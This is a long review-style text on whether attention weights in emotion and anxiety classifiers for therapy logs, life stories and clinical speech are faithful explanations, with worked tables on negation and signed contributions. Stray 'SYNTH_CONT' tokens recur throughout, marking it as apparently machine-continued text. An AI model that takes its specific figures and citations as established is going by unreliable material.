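The best evidence for a mix-up is the study's own example of a positive log, whose writer claims to be interesting and likable enough, because "interesting", "likeable" and "enough" are all listed under "Both". The 2016 study is further evidence. Shickel and colleagues listed the most influential features for each class in a logistic regression, and "calm", "great" and "better" were on the positive list, while "but" came first for "both".

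If the headings are swapped, the contrast for "not" between negative and positive logs is larger. The 14.7 printed under "Positive" would belong to logs labelled neither positive nor negative. Subtracting the three listed values from the overall total leaves 6.7 for positive logs, or about 0.7% of their attention instead of 1.6%. The share in negative logs stays at 6.7%.

The overall column also omits words whose totals are high enough to be listed. "Better" has 137.8 in one class and 18.0 in another, so its total is at least 155.8, which should put it eighth. "Wont" and "cant" are missing too, although their values in the negative column alone exceed the 76.1 of the last word listed, "anxiety". The article doesn't explain these omissions. The absence of "better" matters because it would have been the only plainly pleasant word in a list that Shickel and colleagues present as evidence of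 worry and negativity.

It is also unclear which predictions the table covers. Five-fold cross-validation produces five trained networks, each tested on a different fifth of the logs. The caption mentions an unseen test set, which could mean one fifth or all five together. The difference is probably unimportant for "worried", but it could be decisive for "strife", which has a value of 8.3 under "Positive". If the table covers only one fifth, or about 774 logs, "strife" would have received a total weight of about 0.64. Each log contributes a total weight of one, so a single occurrence of the word could account for that.

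### What Shickel and colleagues concluded

The researchers were not surprised that worry and anxiety were prominent in a therapy service. They described the top words as relating to "worry, anxiety, and overall negativity", but did not discuss negation separately. They also made the stronger claim that the presence of such words is "an immediate indicator of negative valence".

The table cannot establish this, because it gives total attention, not the share of logs with "worried" that were negative. It is probably true of "worried", which got 99% of its attention in logs labelled negative, but doubtful for the wider family of words. In the 2016 regression, "worried" was the top feature for negative logs, but "no anxiety", "no worries" and "not anxious" were among the top ten for positive ones. That regression is a different classifier, so it can't confirm that the network relied on "worried",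 but it suggests that the word was informative about the labels.

Shickel and colleagues did not delete the listed words to see whether the predictions would change. They also did not score the words with another attribution method or check whether a second training run would produce a similar list. Outside researchers can't easily run these checks because the logs are private to protect the patients.

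The clinical suggestions go much further than the experiments. Shickel and colleagues write that a therapist could use the classifier to judge when to change or end treatment, and that regular swings in valence might point to bipolar disorder. But the reported results only compare predictions with the annotators' labels, not with diagnoses or the course of treatment. The researchers also see believability as a benefit, since patients who doubt their therapist might trust a machine's feedback as more objective. They cite evidence that people widely accept personality feedback that seems objective, especially if it is fairly general and positive. That seems more like a reason for caution, because people would accept such feedback whether or not it was accurate.

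### How the forms could have shaped the list

Shickel and colleagues attributed the large share of negative logs to who seeks therapy, but the forms that clients filled in may matter as much. TAO Connect's *Using Logs to Reduce Anxiety* (2017) describes the four forms in its anxiety treatment and counts the responses from October 2014 to July 2017. The Anxiety Monitoring Log had the most responses, with 3,393. Clients use it to rate an episode of anxiety and describe the situation, their worries and possible triggers. The Challenge Log, with 1,009 responses, has the same questions and adds an exercise in finding another view of the situation. Together the two logs account for two thirds of the 6,579 responses.

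Someone who answers a question about worries is likely to write "worried". The form may therefore have made the word common in these logs, and a sum of attention weights rises with every occurrence. TAO Connect's *Anxiety Monitoring Log* page links the form to a session called "Understanding Anxiety and Worry", so clients may also have picked up the vocabulary there. It is hard to tell how strong this effect was, because the 2017 study doesn't break down its data by form and its logs may have included forms for depression.

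The forms could also have given the network a shortcut. The study's negative example (not interesting, bad at parties) and its positive one (interesting and likable enough) read like the two halves of a Challenge Log, an anxious thought and the reply to it. If that pattern was common, the network could have classified texts well by recognising which question a client was answering. "Worried" would then get a high weight partly because it tends to appear in the worries box, and the list might look quite different for people who write without a form.

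In a later study by the same group, words from the writing prompts clearly ended up among the classifier's top words. Shickel, Siegel and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection and Classification of Cognitive Distortions in Mental Health Text*, asked crowdworkers to read a description of an unhelpful thinking pattern and then describe a time when they had thought that way. They trained a logistic regression to recognise 15 such patterns in 7,666 passages. The top word for the pattern called "should's" was "should", the top word for "fallacy of change" was "change", and the top words for "blaming" were "blame" and "blamed". They acknowledged that scripted prompts might not produce the kind of text people write on their own.

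Annotators found at least one distorted thought in 89% of the same study's 1,799 TAO logs. This time Shickel and colleagues linked the imbalance to the anxiety monitoring forms.

Class imbalance affects the list in two ways. Negative logs contribute about six times as much attention to the overall column as positive ones because the network labels about six times as many logs negative. The network also had about 2,460 negative logs to learn from but only about 400 positive ones, so it probably learned words for distress better than words for relief. A service with more contented clients could get a different list from the same design.

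Length is another possible influence. In the 2016 data, the most negative responses were often longer, though the correlation was weak across the whole set. The researchers included word count as an explicit feature in their logistic regression. The recurrent network could also have used length without this showing in the attention table.

### Later work on the same task

For the distortion study, Shickel and colleagues switched from attention weights to logistic regression coefficients as the source of their word lists. They tried recurrent networks again, but logistic regression performed best, which they attributed partly to the small datasets. They also called logistic regression "highly transparent". Unlike an attention weight, a coefficient has a sign, which shows whether a word or phrase raises or lowers the score for a class.

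Shickel, Heesacker and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Emotional Valence Prediction in Mental Health Text via Deep Transfer Learning*, returned to the four valence classes and compared several methods on therapy logs. BERT gave the best results, which they present in their abstract as further support for transfer learning. They don't mention attention weights or an analysis of individual words there, so the better classifier adds no support for the 2017 list.

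More recent work on therapy language often scores whole statements. Faust and colleagues used a BERT model to rate each utterance in their recorded sessions from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), and argued that dictionaries of single words cannot handle negation. Their sample transcript shows that a transformer can get related constructions wrong. A client who has learned to pause and observe her feelings says that "naturally there is less overwhelm", and the model scores the utterance −1. It may have responded to "overwhelm" without accounting for "less", but we can't tell from the score alone.

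## Whether high-attention words match human ratings of emotion

Shickel and colleagues relied on their own judgement when they described the top words of their 2017 list as words of worry. An emotion lexicon, which lists words with human ratings of valence or another emotional quality, allows a more systematic comparison because the raters knew nothing about the classifier or its texts. If the words with high attention weights also have extreme ratings, the weights match people's sense of which words are emotional.

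### Film reviews and life stories

Wu and colleagues compared high-attention words with human ratings of emotion, using their method of tracing attention from the context vector back to the words. They trained two transformers. One sorted sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive, with 47.5% accuracy. The other predicted valence in the Stanford Emotional Narratives Dataset (SEND), which contains transcripts of 193 videos of people describing emotional events in their lives. Observers continuously rated how the speaker seemed to feel as they watched each video. Wu and colleagues split the transcripts into five-second windows of about 13 words, and the model predicted the average rating in each.

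They measured success on SEND with the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC):

CCC = 2ρσ_xσ_y / (σ_x² + σ_y² + (μ_x − μ_y)²)

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation between the predictions x and the ratings y, σ stands for their standard deviations, and μ for their means. The CCC is 1 only if the predictions equal the ratings. A network scores below 1 if its predictions rise and fall at the right moments but are always too positive. The transformer reached 0.54, while people averaged 0.50 on the same task.

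For the comparison with human ratings, Wu and colleagues used the large 2013 lexicon, in which about 20 volunteers rated each of nearly 14,000 words. On the scale they used, 1 is the unpleasant end and 9 the pleasant end. They averaged each word's attention score over its occurrences in the test texts, which gave them 2,335 words from the reviews and 660 from the stories that were also in the lexicon. Attention scores have no sign, so they expected high scores for very pleasant and very unpleasant words and low scores in between. To test for this U shape, they fitted a curve:

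A_w = b_0 + b_1 V_w + b_2 V_w²

A_w is the average attention score of word w, and V_w is its valence rating. A positive b_2 means the curve bends upwards. The estimate of b_2 was 0.283 for the reviews and 0.242 for the stories, and values this large would very rarely occur by chance (p < .001 for both).

These coefficients are not correlations, and the size of b_2 depends on the number of words because of how the regression rescales its terms. The share of variation that the bend explains is a better measure of the relationship's strength, and it can be calculated from the published test statistics. For the reviews, t was 7.04, and 7.04² / (7.04² + 2,332) is about 0.02, so the bend explains at most about 2% of the variation in attention scores between words. The same calculation gives at most 6% for the stories. Part of the remaining variation is noise, since many words occur only once or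 twice in the test texts. Even so, a word's valence rating is a poor predictor of how much attention it received.

A positive b_2 also doesn't prove that both ends of the curve rise. The unpleasant end matters for research on negative valence, so separate tests of the two halves would have been more informative. Wu and colleagues do offer some support from the individual attention heads. Every head put more attention on strongly emotional words than expected by chance. In texts with at least one very unpleasant word, one head in the SEND network put 24% of its attention on such words, compared with about 15% for the other heads.

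### Attention fits the lexicon better than gradients do

Wu and colleagues repeated the regression with gradient scores (the output's sensitivity to each word) and found no clear U shape (p = .19 for the reviews and .28 for the stories). Attention and gradient scores were still correlated, at 0.80 on the reviews and 0.37 on the stories. The U shape accounted for so little of the variation in attention that gradient scores could lack it and still correlate with attention at 0.80.

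Wu and colleagues suggest that there may be some value in looking at attention alone. That is reasonable for finding emotional words, but the same result looks less favourable if the aim is to explain the prediction, because gradients at least directly measure how the output responds to the input. The disagreement shows that fitting a lexicon and measuring the output's sensitivity are different things. It doesn't show that attention is wrong, since gradients have problems of their own. A researcher who used the lexicon to choose between the two scores would be choosing the more plausible one.

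A match between attention weights and a lexicon cannot establish that the weights are faithful to how the classifier makes its predictions. Suppose we set every number in the last layer's matrix W_c of a recurrent classifier to zero. The classifier then gives the same probabilities for every text, so no word influences the prediction. The network computes the attention weights before this layer, so the weights and their fit with the lexicon stay the same.

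A poor match doesn't establish unfaithfulness either. If a classifier has learned that students use the word "thesis" mainly when they are miserable, a faithful explanation has to give "thesis" a high score, although most people would rate the word as fairly neutral. A good match supports plausibility. It also suggests that training directed attention towards emotional vocabulary, which tells us something about the network but doesn't explain its predictions.

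### Deleting the words that received most attention

*Attention Uncovers Task-Relevant Semantics in Emotional Narrative Understanding* (Nguyen, Wu and Ong, 2021), from the same group, came closer to testing faithfulness. It cited the earlier lexicon comparison and did not include a new one. For the SEND stories, the group used a recurrent network with an attention layer much like the one in the therapy-log classifier to turn each five-second window into one vector. A second recurrent network then processed these vectors in order.

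They tried six sources of word vectors and trained each version 20 times. The mean CCC was 0.58 with GloVe, which gives a word the same vector in every context, and 0.65 with BERT. A GloVe version without attention reached only 0.45 with the same windows, but it used the last hidden state of each window instead of an average, so the difference doesn't show what the learned weights add to a plain average of the words.

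Adjectives received the most attention with all six kinds of vector. Among words that occurred at least five times, words such as "sick", "blessed", "crying" and "summer" had the highest average attention. In one story, the predicted valence fell in the window where the speaker mentioned "crying".

For the deletion test, Nguyen and colleagues took the best training run for each kind of vector and removed each window's most-attended word. With GloVe, the CCC fell from 0.60 to 0.38, and to 0.31 when they removed a second word. With BERT, removing one word lowered it from 0.69 to 0.58. Removing the same number of words at random lowered the CCC much less, except with GPT-2, an early language model that reads from left to right. With GPT-2, both kinds of deletion had similar effects, and the most-attended words also looked less emotional than those with the other vectors.

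Nguyen and colleagues don't know why GPT-2 was different, but suggest that its performance depended more on other parts of the network. Low accuracy alone can't be the reason, because ELECTRA, another transformer, did slightly worse than GPT-2 (0.38 against 0.40) and still showed the usual gap between the two kinds of deletion.

This is much better evidence than a lexicon match, because it depends on what the network does when the words are gone. But random deletion is an easy comparison to beat, because a random word from a spoken story is often "the", "and" or "so". A harder comparison would be to delete the word in each window with the most extreme lexicon rating. If that lowered the CCC as much, the attention weights would add nothing beyond the lexicon. The experiment also measured agreement with the observers, not how far each prediction changed, so it is only an indirect test of what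 drove individual predictions.

### Where readers look

In *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?*, Zhao, Zhang and Zhang (2022) compared attention weights with the eye movements of people reading sentences for their sentiment. One dataset had 400 sentences from film reviews and 12 readers, and the other had 392 sentences and 7 readers. The four words with the most attention and the four that readers looked at most overlapped by about 50% in the first dataset and 40% in the second. This is well above chance, since two random choices of four words from a twenty-word sentence would overlap by 20% on average.

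The correlations are harder to interpret because Zhao and colleagues averaged the absolute values of each sentence's correlation, which makes even unrelated scores look somewhat related. For example, the average between attention and randomly generated weights was 0.22 in one dataset and 0.20 in the other.

Both readers and networks favoured adjectives. In the first dataset, adjectives were 1.67 times as common among the three words with the most attention as in the sentences overall, and 2.04 times as common among the three words that readers fixated most often. In the second dataset, the figures were 2.87 for attention and 1.78 for readers. Attention also picked out words from a sentiment dictionary more often than random weights did. Readers also spend longer on long and unfamiliar words, so where they look depends on more than emotion.

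The network in these comparisons had no recurrent layer, so a word's score depended only on the word itself. When Zhao and colleagues added a recurrent layer, the distribution of the weights changed significantly, so their results may not apply to classifiers like the one for therapy logs.

They also compared the weights behind correct and incorrect predictions, using measures such as the range and skew of the weights in each sentence. Only one measure, in one dataset, differed significantly, though their strict threshold of p < .001 makes differences easy to miss. Still, a user probably can't expect to recognise a wrong prediction from the overall pattern of highlighting.

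Similarity to human reading isn't a reliable sign of a good network. *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) recorded the eye movements of 23 people as they read film plots and answered questions about them. Greater similarity to human attention went with better performance in recurrent and convolutional networks, but not in XLNet, a transformer that outperformed the others.

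### Exams, grandfathers and rain

The lists of high-attention words look less clear-cut when the model predicts how people say they feel. In Tammewar, Cervone and colleagues (2019), *Modeling user context for valence prediction from narratives*, each speaker told two negative and then two positive stories in German, for about five minutes each, and rated their own valence before and after every story. The researchers used 288 stories from the 72 speakers who had four usable ones, and predicted whether valence after a story was low, medium or high.

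A recurrent network with attention was right 58.2% of the time using the current story alone, 62.4% with the previous story added, and 61.8% with all the stories so far. These differences are small given that there were only 216 predictions, since the first stories served only as context. A simpler classifier reached 66.3% when it was given the speaker's previous valence rating, so knowing how people felt a few minutes earlier was more useful than the information the networks extracted from the earlier stories.

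Tammewar and colleagues displayed the attention weights for one speaker, whose valence the network had predicted correctly every time. Feeling words such as "zufrieden" (content) received some of the weight. But "opa" (grandpa), "uni", "uhm" and "abi" (the German school-leaving exam) also received high weights, and "abi" stood out in three stories in a row. The researchers interpreted such words as possible triggers of emotion, and "uhm" as a sign that speaking style is related to mood.

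In a separate linear classifier, examined as a check, "abi" and "uhm" were both among the ten most important features for the current story. This suggests that the words were informative in these data, but it doesn't show why they were informative or whether the recurrent network used them. The speakers in the original dataset were 22 years old on average, so a school-leaving exam was a natural subject for a story. And because the negative stories always came first, a word typical of happy stories could help a network predict which half of the session a story came from. A therapist who saw "abi" highlighted might conclude that the exam still affected the speaker's mood, when the network had only recognised a type of story.

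Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Wearable Sensor Data and Self-reported Diaries for Personalized Affect Forecasting*, tried to predict feelings a week ahead. They followed 25 students for a year with a smart ring, a smartwatch and a diary app. The students rated ten positive and ten negative feelings. The researchers averaged each set into a positive or negative affect score and labelled it high or low, leaving out the middle 20% of values. A compact version of BERT reduced the diary text to a single number, which a second transformer combined with the sensor data.

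"Ashamed" and "shitty" had high attention scores, as one might hope, but so did "easily", "drove", "console", "exercise" and "rain". The highest-scoring words were also largely the same for positive and negative affect, which is surprising if they are supposed to explain the forecasts, since the two vary somewhat independently. Attention may mark words as informative without showing which outcome they favour, or the language model may have had most of its attention pattern before it was trained on the diaries. The study doesn't report which layers or heads the scores came from, so it is difficult to choose between these explanations.

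The diaries may have contributed little to the forecasts. For positive affect, accuracy was 82.50% with the diaries and 81.08% without them. For negative affect, it was 82.11% without them, but Yang, Wang and colleagues report the accuracy with them as 82.76% in the abstract and 87.76% in the results table and the conclusion. The diaries therefore added either 0.65 or 5.65 percentage points. If the lower figure is correct, the attention scores describe a part of the system that hardly affected its forecasts of negative affect.

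### A lexicon for anxiety

General valence ratings are too broad to check whether a list of words is about worry. *WorryWords* (Mohammad, 2024) provides a more specific standard. More than a thousand people rated 44,450 English words from −3 (very calm) to 3 (very anxious), with an average of 8.5 ratings per word. When Mohammad repeatedly split each word's ratings into two random halves, the rankings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.82. About 27% of the words had some association with anxiety, 13% with calmness and 60% with neither.

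The correlation between anxiety and valence was only −0.47, so words would often rank differently in the two lexicons. For example, "hopeless" is more unpleasant than "frenzy", but "frenzy" is more closely associated with anxiety. "Pity" and "aloof" are unpleasant words that raters associated with calm. If a classifier's top words had extreme valence ratings but moderate anxiety ratings, it would be misleading to call them a list of worries.

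For the 2017 list, the comparison would be partly circular. The raters' instructions gave "worried" and "nervous" as examples of anxiety, so those two words would almost certainly get high ratings. Less obvious words, such as "awkward" and "strangers", would be more informative. The list's many negations would still be a problem, because "not" and "didnt" have no clear emotional quality.

Any lexicon works better on large collections of text than on single texts. Mohammad tested this on Reddit posts that people had labelled as stressed or not stressed. The average anxiety rating of the words in a post correlated with the label at 0.55. When he averaged over groups of 50 posts, the correlation rose to 0.90. Mohammad advises against drawing conclusions about a single sentence from its words, and against using the lexicon on its own to detect anxiety disorders.

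Ratings also apply to a word's most common meaning. In the diary study, "console" could mean a games console or comforting someone, and a lexicon has one rating for both. *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity* (2026) examines this problem by comparing the strongest emotion people associate with a word in isolation and in context. In one part of the study, 23 people could also judge isolated words to be both positive and negative, or neither, which a single scale doesn't allow.

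A word's high rating can reflect a topic more than a feeling. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) contains short emotional stories written without emotion words, each paired with a neutral version. VADER, a widely used sentiment lexicon with added rules, still gave the emotional stories significantly different scores from the neutral ones, because it responded to words such as "death" in stories about medical failures and "withdrawal" in stories about financial betrayal. It also responded to technical words such as "error" and "block" in some of the neutral texts. A classifier that had mainly learned to recognise topics could therefore produce a list of high-attention words that matches a lexicon quite well.

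### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection* (2026) notes that most explainable methods for detecting depression rely on attention weights or predefined features of language. Recent comparisons with human word ratings, however, have started to examine other parts of the network. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) used the same 13,915 English words as Wu and colleagues, along with ratings for 11,310 Chinese words. It broke a language model's internal vectors into many separate features and trained a second program to predict the ratings from those features. This tests whether the language model contains information about valence, not whether a given prediction depends on it.

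Depression classifiers often include features from LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words into categories such as affect and self-reference. If these features improve accuracy, the psychological categories may not be the reason, because any features with a similar structure might help just as much. *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (2026) tests this on five English and Chinese collections by replacing the real features with matched substitutes. A similar control would strengthen the comparison between attention and valence. Researchers could shuffle the valence ratings among words of similar frequency and part of speech, then check whether the U shape disappeared. If it remained, it would reflect attention to adjectives or rare words rather than to emotion.

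Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, found that a large language model's attention varies with the emotional tone of a passage. They summarised the attention patterns with measures such as how far attention reaches and how evenly it spreads. A separate classifier given only these measures identified a passage's emotion label with 86% accuracy. Attention was more concentrated for sadness and disgust, and more diffuse for anger and excitement. The study was about how tone affects a model's answers to factual questions. Its measures describe the overall shape of the attention, so they don't show whether it falls on the emotional words.

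## What a high weight on "worry" or "not" can mean

Because attention weights are never below zero, a high weight on "worried" doesn't show whether the word pushed the prediction towards "negative" or away from it. A therapist who sees the word highlighted in a log will probably assume it pushed the prediction towards "negative". In a recurrent classifier with an attention layer, the direction depends on a second number for each word, which attention displays leave out.

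### Signed contributions

Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, split the output of a two-class classifier into one term per word. The last layer multiplies each entry of the context vector by a learned number and adds up the results. Call the list of learned numbers w, and let a total above zero mean that the classifier predicts "negative". Since the context vector c is Σ_i a_i h_i, the total s (leaving out a constant) is:

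s = w · c = Σ_i a_i (w · h_i)

The factor w · h_i measures how strongly the hidden state at word i counts as evidence for the negative class, and it can be above or below zero. A word's contribution is this evidence times its weight. Here are some invented values for the text "not worried today":

| Word | Attention weight | Evidence for "negative" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
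| worried | 0.4 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| today | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to −0.3, so the classifier predicts that the text is not negative (the probability of "negative" is about 0.43). "Worried" has a high weight even though it made this prediction less likely. In a word list that covers all texts, its weight of 0.4 would count the same as if it came from a log about a real worry.

A word's contribution can differ from the amount the total would change without it. "Today" contributes nothing, but its share of the attention lowers the weights on the other two words. If it were removed and nothing else changed, those weights would grow to 0.56 and 0.44, and the total would move from −0.30 to −0.33.

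With more than two classes, a word's contribution is positive or negative only relative to a stated pair of classes. Each word contributes to every class's score, and adding the same amount to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. In the four-class therapy-log task, for example, "but" could push a log away from "positive" and towards "both".

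Signed contributions are easy to compute when the last layer is linear, as in *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM*. That study still describes the unsigned attention step as an aid to interpretability.

Sun and Lu also analysed how words gain high weights during training. They used a simple network with no encoder, so each word had the same vector in every text. Words that occurred mainly in one class, whether positive or negative, tended to gain attention, while neutral words gained little. But if the vector that scores words for attention points in nearly the same direction as w, or nearly the opposite one, and the network also divides the attention scores by a large constant, words from one class gain attention while words from the other lose it. A list of high-weight words that are almost all unpleasant could therefore come from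 a network for which pleasant words were just as informative.

The word with the highest weight often lowers the probability of the predicted class. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed or masked the highest-weighted word in each text and checked whether that probability fell. If it rose, the word had been lowering it, which happened in 31% of cases for Yelp reviews and 28% for news articles. Removing a word with no systematic effect would raise the probability about half the time, so the weights did better than chance, but nearly a third of the top highlights would still mislead a user. The classifier labeled one review negative that contained both "good service" and "horrible garbage", and the attention weights did not show that the two phrases had opposite effects.

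Liu and colleagues then multiplied each attention weight by its gradient. For the linear classifier above, the gradient of s is w · h_i, so the product is the signed contribution. The failure rates fell to 2% for Yelp and 3% for news. Liu and colleagues stress the importance of the sign, but the size of the gradient seems to matter at least as much in their results. The rates were 16% and 18% with only the sign, and 15% and 7% with only the size. Since the size gives no direction, it must have helped by moving a word with more influence on the output to the top.

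### Four readings of "not"

A signed contribution still doesn't explain why "not" had its effect. The word may reverse the meaning of a neighbour. In *DASentimental*, Fatima, Li and colleagues (2021) built this assumption into a program that estimates depression, anxiety and stress from text. It replaces a negated emotion word with its antonym, so "not happy" counts as "sad". They call this a first, simple approach, and it has limits, since someone who is "not sad" may not be happy either. If a classifier had learned a similar rule, the contribution of "not" would depend on the next word, pushing "not interesting" towards the negative class and "not worried" away from it.

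People who feel bad may also use more negation, because they write more about what they can't do, didn't do or won't manage. The words "couldnt", "wont" and "cant" on the 2017 list would fit this. If so, "not" would push a text towards the negative class whatever came next, even in "not worried".

A further possibility is that the hidden state at "not" carries the meaning of nearby words. In a bidirectional network, the hidden state at "not" in "not worried today" also reflects "worried today". The evidence of −1.0 in the example could then belong to the whole phrase. (This mixing is also one reason why attention weights can be unfaithful.)

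Finally, "not" may simply be frequent, in which case its mean relative weight should be close to 1.

The therapy-log table provides some evidence that frequency alone doesn't explain the high weight on "not". The word received about 90% of its attention in logs that the classifier labelled negative, although only about 58% of logs got that label. If "not" were equally common and equally weighted in all logs, its share would be close to 58%. But the 90% figure doesn't show which of the other readings is right, because a log such as "I'm not interesting" would raise it whether the network had reversed "interesting", learned that "not" is a bad sign, or stored the whole phrase in one hidden state.

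The theory in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* supports the same reading. In a simple network, a high mean weight on "not" would suggest that the word is connected with the labels, rather than just frequent.

### Whether classifiers handle negation

One way to test for reversal is to change only the negating word and compare the outputs. Tripodi, Buda and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing effective de-escalation of crisis conversations using transformer-based models and trend statistics*, give an example of such a minimal pair (two texts that differ in one controlled respect). They work at Crisis Text Line, which offers counselling by text message, and wanted to score the valence of millions of messages. On their scale, 0 is the most negative score and 1 the most positive:

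| Text | VADER | BERT-based model | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| I feel like everyone really cares about me | 0.850 | 0.630 | 1.0 |
| I feel like nobody really cares about me | 0.850 | 0.335 | 0.0 |

The VADER lexicon has rules for some negations, but "nobody" evidently had no effect here. The BERT-based model, which Tripodi and colleagues trained, put the two sentences on opposite sides of the neutral point. Llama, a general language model, did too, but it put them at opposite extremes of the scale.

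To validate their BERT-based model, Tripodi and colleagues had people rate Reddit messages, with a median of 80 raters per message. On the final 385 messages, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the model's scores and the average human ratings was 0.643, compared with 0.518 for VADER and 0.594 for Llama. This means the model put about 82% of message pairs in the same order as the raters, and VADER about 76%. The researchers had dropped 40 messages on which ratings did not follow the usual pattern, which may have removed some of the harder cases. They have not yet validated the model on crisis messages, because privacy rules prevent outside raters from seeing them.

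The validation has no separate results for negated messages, and some of the training data could have taught the model to ignore negation. Tripodi and colleagues had a language model write 1,549 messages, each around a given word such as "failure" or "relief", and labelled each message with that word's score in a lexicon. A message about not being a failure would have got the same label as one about being a failure. The other 5,542 training texts were social media posts rated by people, and the model may have learned about negation from those.

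A correct reversal can also come from a crude rule. In *Reducing social biases in text-based emotion prediction*, Plisiecki (2026) built a network that receives the emotional values of the words and the grammatical links between them, but not the words themselves. This is meant to stop it from learning prejudices about particular people or groups. The network gave "I am happy" a valence of 0.68 and "I am not happy" 0.43. The word "not" stood out clearly in the attention display for the second sentence, so a reader would naturally conclude that the network had applied "not" to "happy".

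Plisiecki noticed, however, that the network did not pass the emotional information from "happy" through "not". He then tried a negation that leaves the happiness intact. "I am happy, and tall" scored 0.69, and "I am happy, and not tall" scored 0.431. Some people might hear a slight complaint in the second sentence, but the network scored it as almost exactly as unpleasant as not being happy. The display correctly showed that "not" mattered, but it would be a mistake to infer that the network had identified what was negated.

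These are only two pairs of sentences, and the network is less accurate than a good transformer. Its valence scores correlated with human ratings at 0.62 on a standard dataset, compared with 0.75 for RoBERTa. Other classifiers may handle "not tall" correctly, but an attention display wouldn't show whether they do.

### Whose worry, and when

"Worry" can be misleading even without a negation. In "I'm worried about tomorrow", the writer is worried now. In "I used to worry about every exam", the worry is in the past, and the log may describe an improvement. "My mother worries about me" describes someone else's feeling. In "My worry was that they would laugh", the writer may have taken the word from a form that asked for a worry. All four could get the same attention weight on "worry", and a word list would add them together.

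The difference between present and past worry is probably the most important one for a therapist, because clients who are getting better have reason to write about how they used to feel. Training may do little to teach a classifier this difference. If most logs that mention worry are negative, the classifier can label most of them correctly by treating the topic itself as negative.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, tried to separate topic from valence in three small language models. The test used 100 sets of three prompts, such as being accepted into a PhD programme, being rejected from it, and receiving an email about it. Venkatesh measured whether each model's next-word predictions leaned towards words like "congratulations" or words like "sorry". Compared with the neutral prompt, the good news shifted predictions towards the positive words and the bad news shifted them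 towards the negative words in 69%, 80% and 85% of the sets, depending on the model.

Venkatesh compares these rates with a chance level of 50%, but a model that responded only to the topic would shift the same way both times and never pass. The case against pure topic detection is therefore stronger than the paper claims. But "accepted" and "rejected" are pleasant and unpleasant words, so a model could pass by reacting to each word on its own. Bad news had its largest effect 14–27% of the way through the network's layers, and Venkatesh suggests that words like "rejected" may not need much context to trigger a response. A test for "worry" would have to keep the word and change who is worried, or when.

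### Anxiety words and negations in clinical data

Interview data suggest that negation is not a general sign of distress, so a high weight on "not" may have no consistent clinical meaning. In *Depression and Anxiety Have Distinct and Overlapping Language Patterns*, Stade, Ungar and colleagues recorded 486 people in Philadelphia answering questions about recent problems at the start of a diagnostic interview. Generalised anxiety disorder was present in 273 and a current major depressive episode in 228, with considerable overlap. Trained interviewers rated the severity of both conditions, and the researchers compared these ratings with the kinds of words people used.

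People with more severe anxiety used more anxiety words, such as "worried" and "anxious", but fewer negations. The standardised coefficients, which one can read like correlations, were 0.22 and −0.22. After adjustment for depression, they were 0.21 and −0.18. The abstract lists negations among the features specific to anxiety without giving the direction, so readers could easily get it wrong.

Stade and colleagues think the result comes from the interviewer's questions, which covered difficulties with family, work, money, health and so on. People without a problem in some area would say "no" or "not really". More anxious people had more problems to report, so they used these words less. In a therapy log that asks for an anxious thought, "not" could instead go with more anxiety, because the thought itself may be "I'm not interesting".

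The most specific signs of more severe depression included more frequent use of "I", "me" and "my" (0.24), an association that remained after adjustment for anxiety. Anxiety's weaker association with these words (0.15) disappeared after adjustment for depression. Sadness words followed the same pattern, but general negative-emotion words were more specific to anxiety. None of these associations is strong enough to judge an individual. A coefficient of 0.22 corresponds to about 5% of the variation in severity, and all the language features together explained 8% of the variation in anxiety beyond what age, sex and depression explained.

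The task also seems to affect which condition is easier to detect. Fatima and colleagues used data from 200 people who had each listed ten emotions from the past month and filled in a questionnaire. From these lists, their network predicted depression scores with a correlation of 0.7, but anxiety scores with only 0.44. Both correlations may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the network's design using data from all 200 people. They note that depression, anxiety and stress are hard to separate by valence alone, which makes it hard to infer a specific condition from a classifier trained only on valence.

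*Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC*, from July 2026, makes it possible to compare the same word categories across five collections of speech. For each category of the LIWC dictionary, it reports how much more often people with a depression label used such words than people without one. The unit is Cohen's d, the difference between the two group averages in standard deviations:

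| Collection | Setting | People with / without label | Negation | Anxiety words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | English, virtual interviewer | 56 / 133 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| E-DAIC | English, virtual interviewer | 66 / 209 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| EATD | Chinese, recorded tasks | 30 / 132 | 0.63 | −0.24 |
| MODMA | Chinese, clinical speech | 23 / 29 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| PDCH | Chinese, psychiatric consultation | 85 / 14 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

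In the English interviews, anxiety words distinguished the groups and negations barely did. In two of the Chinese collections, it was the other way round. Only the four estimates of 0.60 or more have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, and these intervals aren't adjusted for the many categories the study examined. The difference between the English and Chinese results may not be due to language, because the collections also differ in setting, in how researchers assigned the labels, and in how many of the spoken words the dictionary covers. The figures describe how groups of people talk, so they can't show what any classifier relied on. A dictionary count also treats "worried" in "not worried" as an ordinary anxiety word.

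The study then tested whether the LIWC categories help a classifier that already has numerical summaries of the speech and, in some versions, the transcript. Adding them changed macro F1 by 0.002 in one set-up and −0.008 in another. The study also compared the real category values with substitutes, made by giving each person someone else's values, drawing values at random, or mixing the categories so that none kept its original meaning. The largest average advantage of the real values in the main comparisons was 0.024, and none of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

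This is weak evidence against the categories, because with only five collections the smallest possible p-value was 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The substitutions also replaced all the categories at once. Negations or anxiety words might still help on their own in a setting where people use them differently, as the table suggests for negations in EATD and MODMA.

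## Changing the weights to see whether the prediction depends on them

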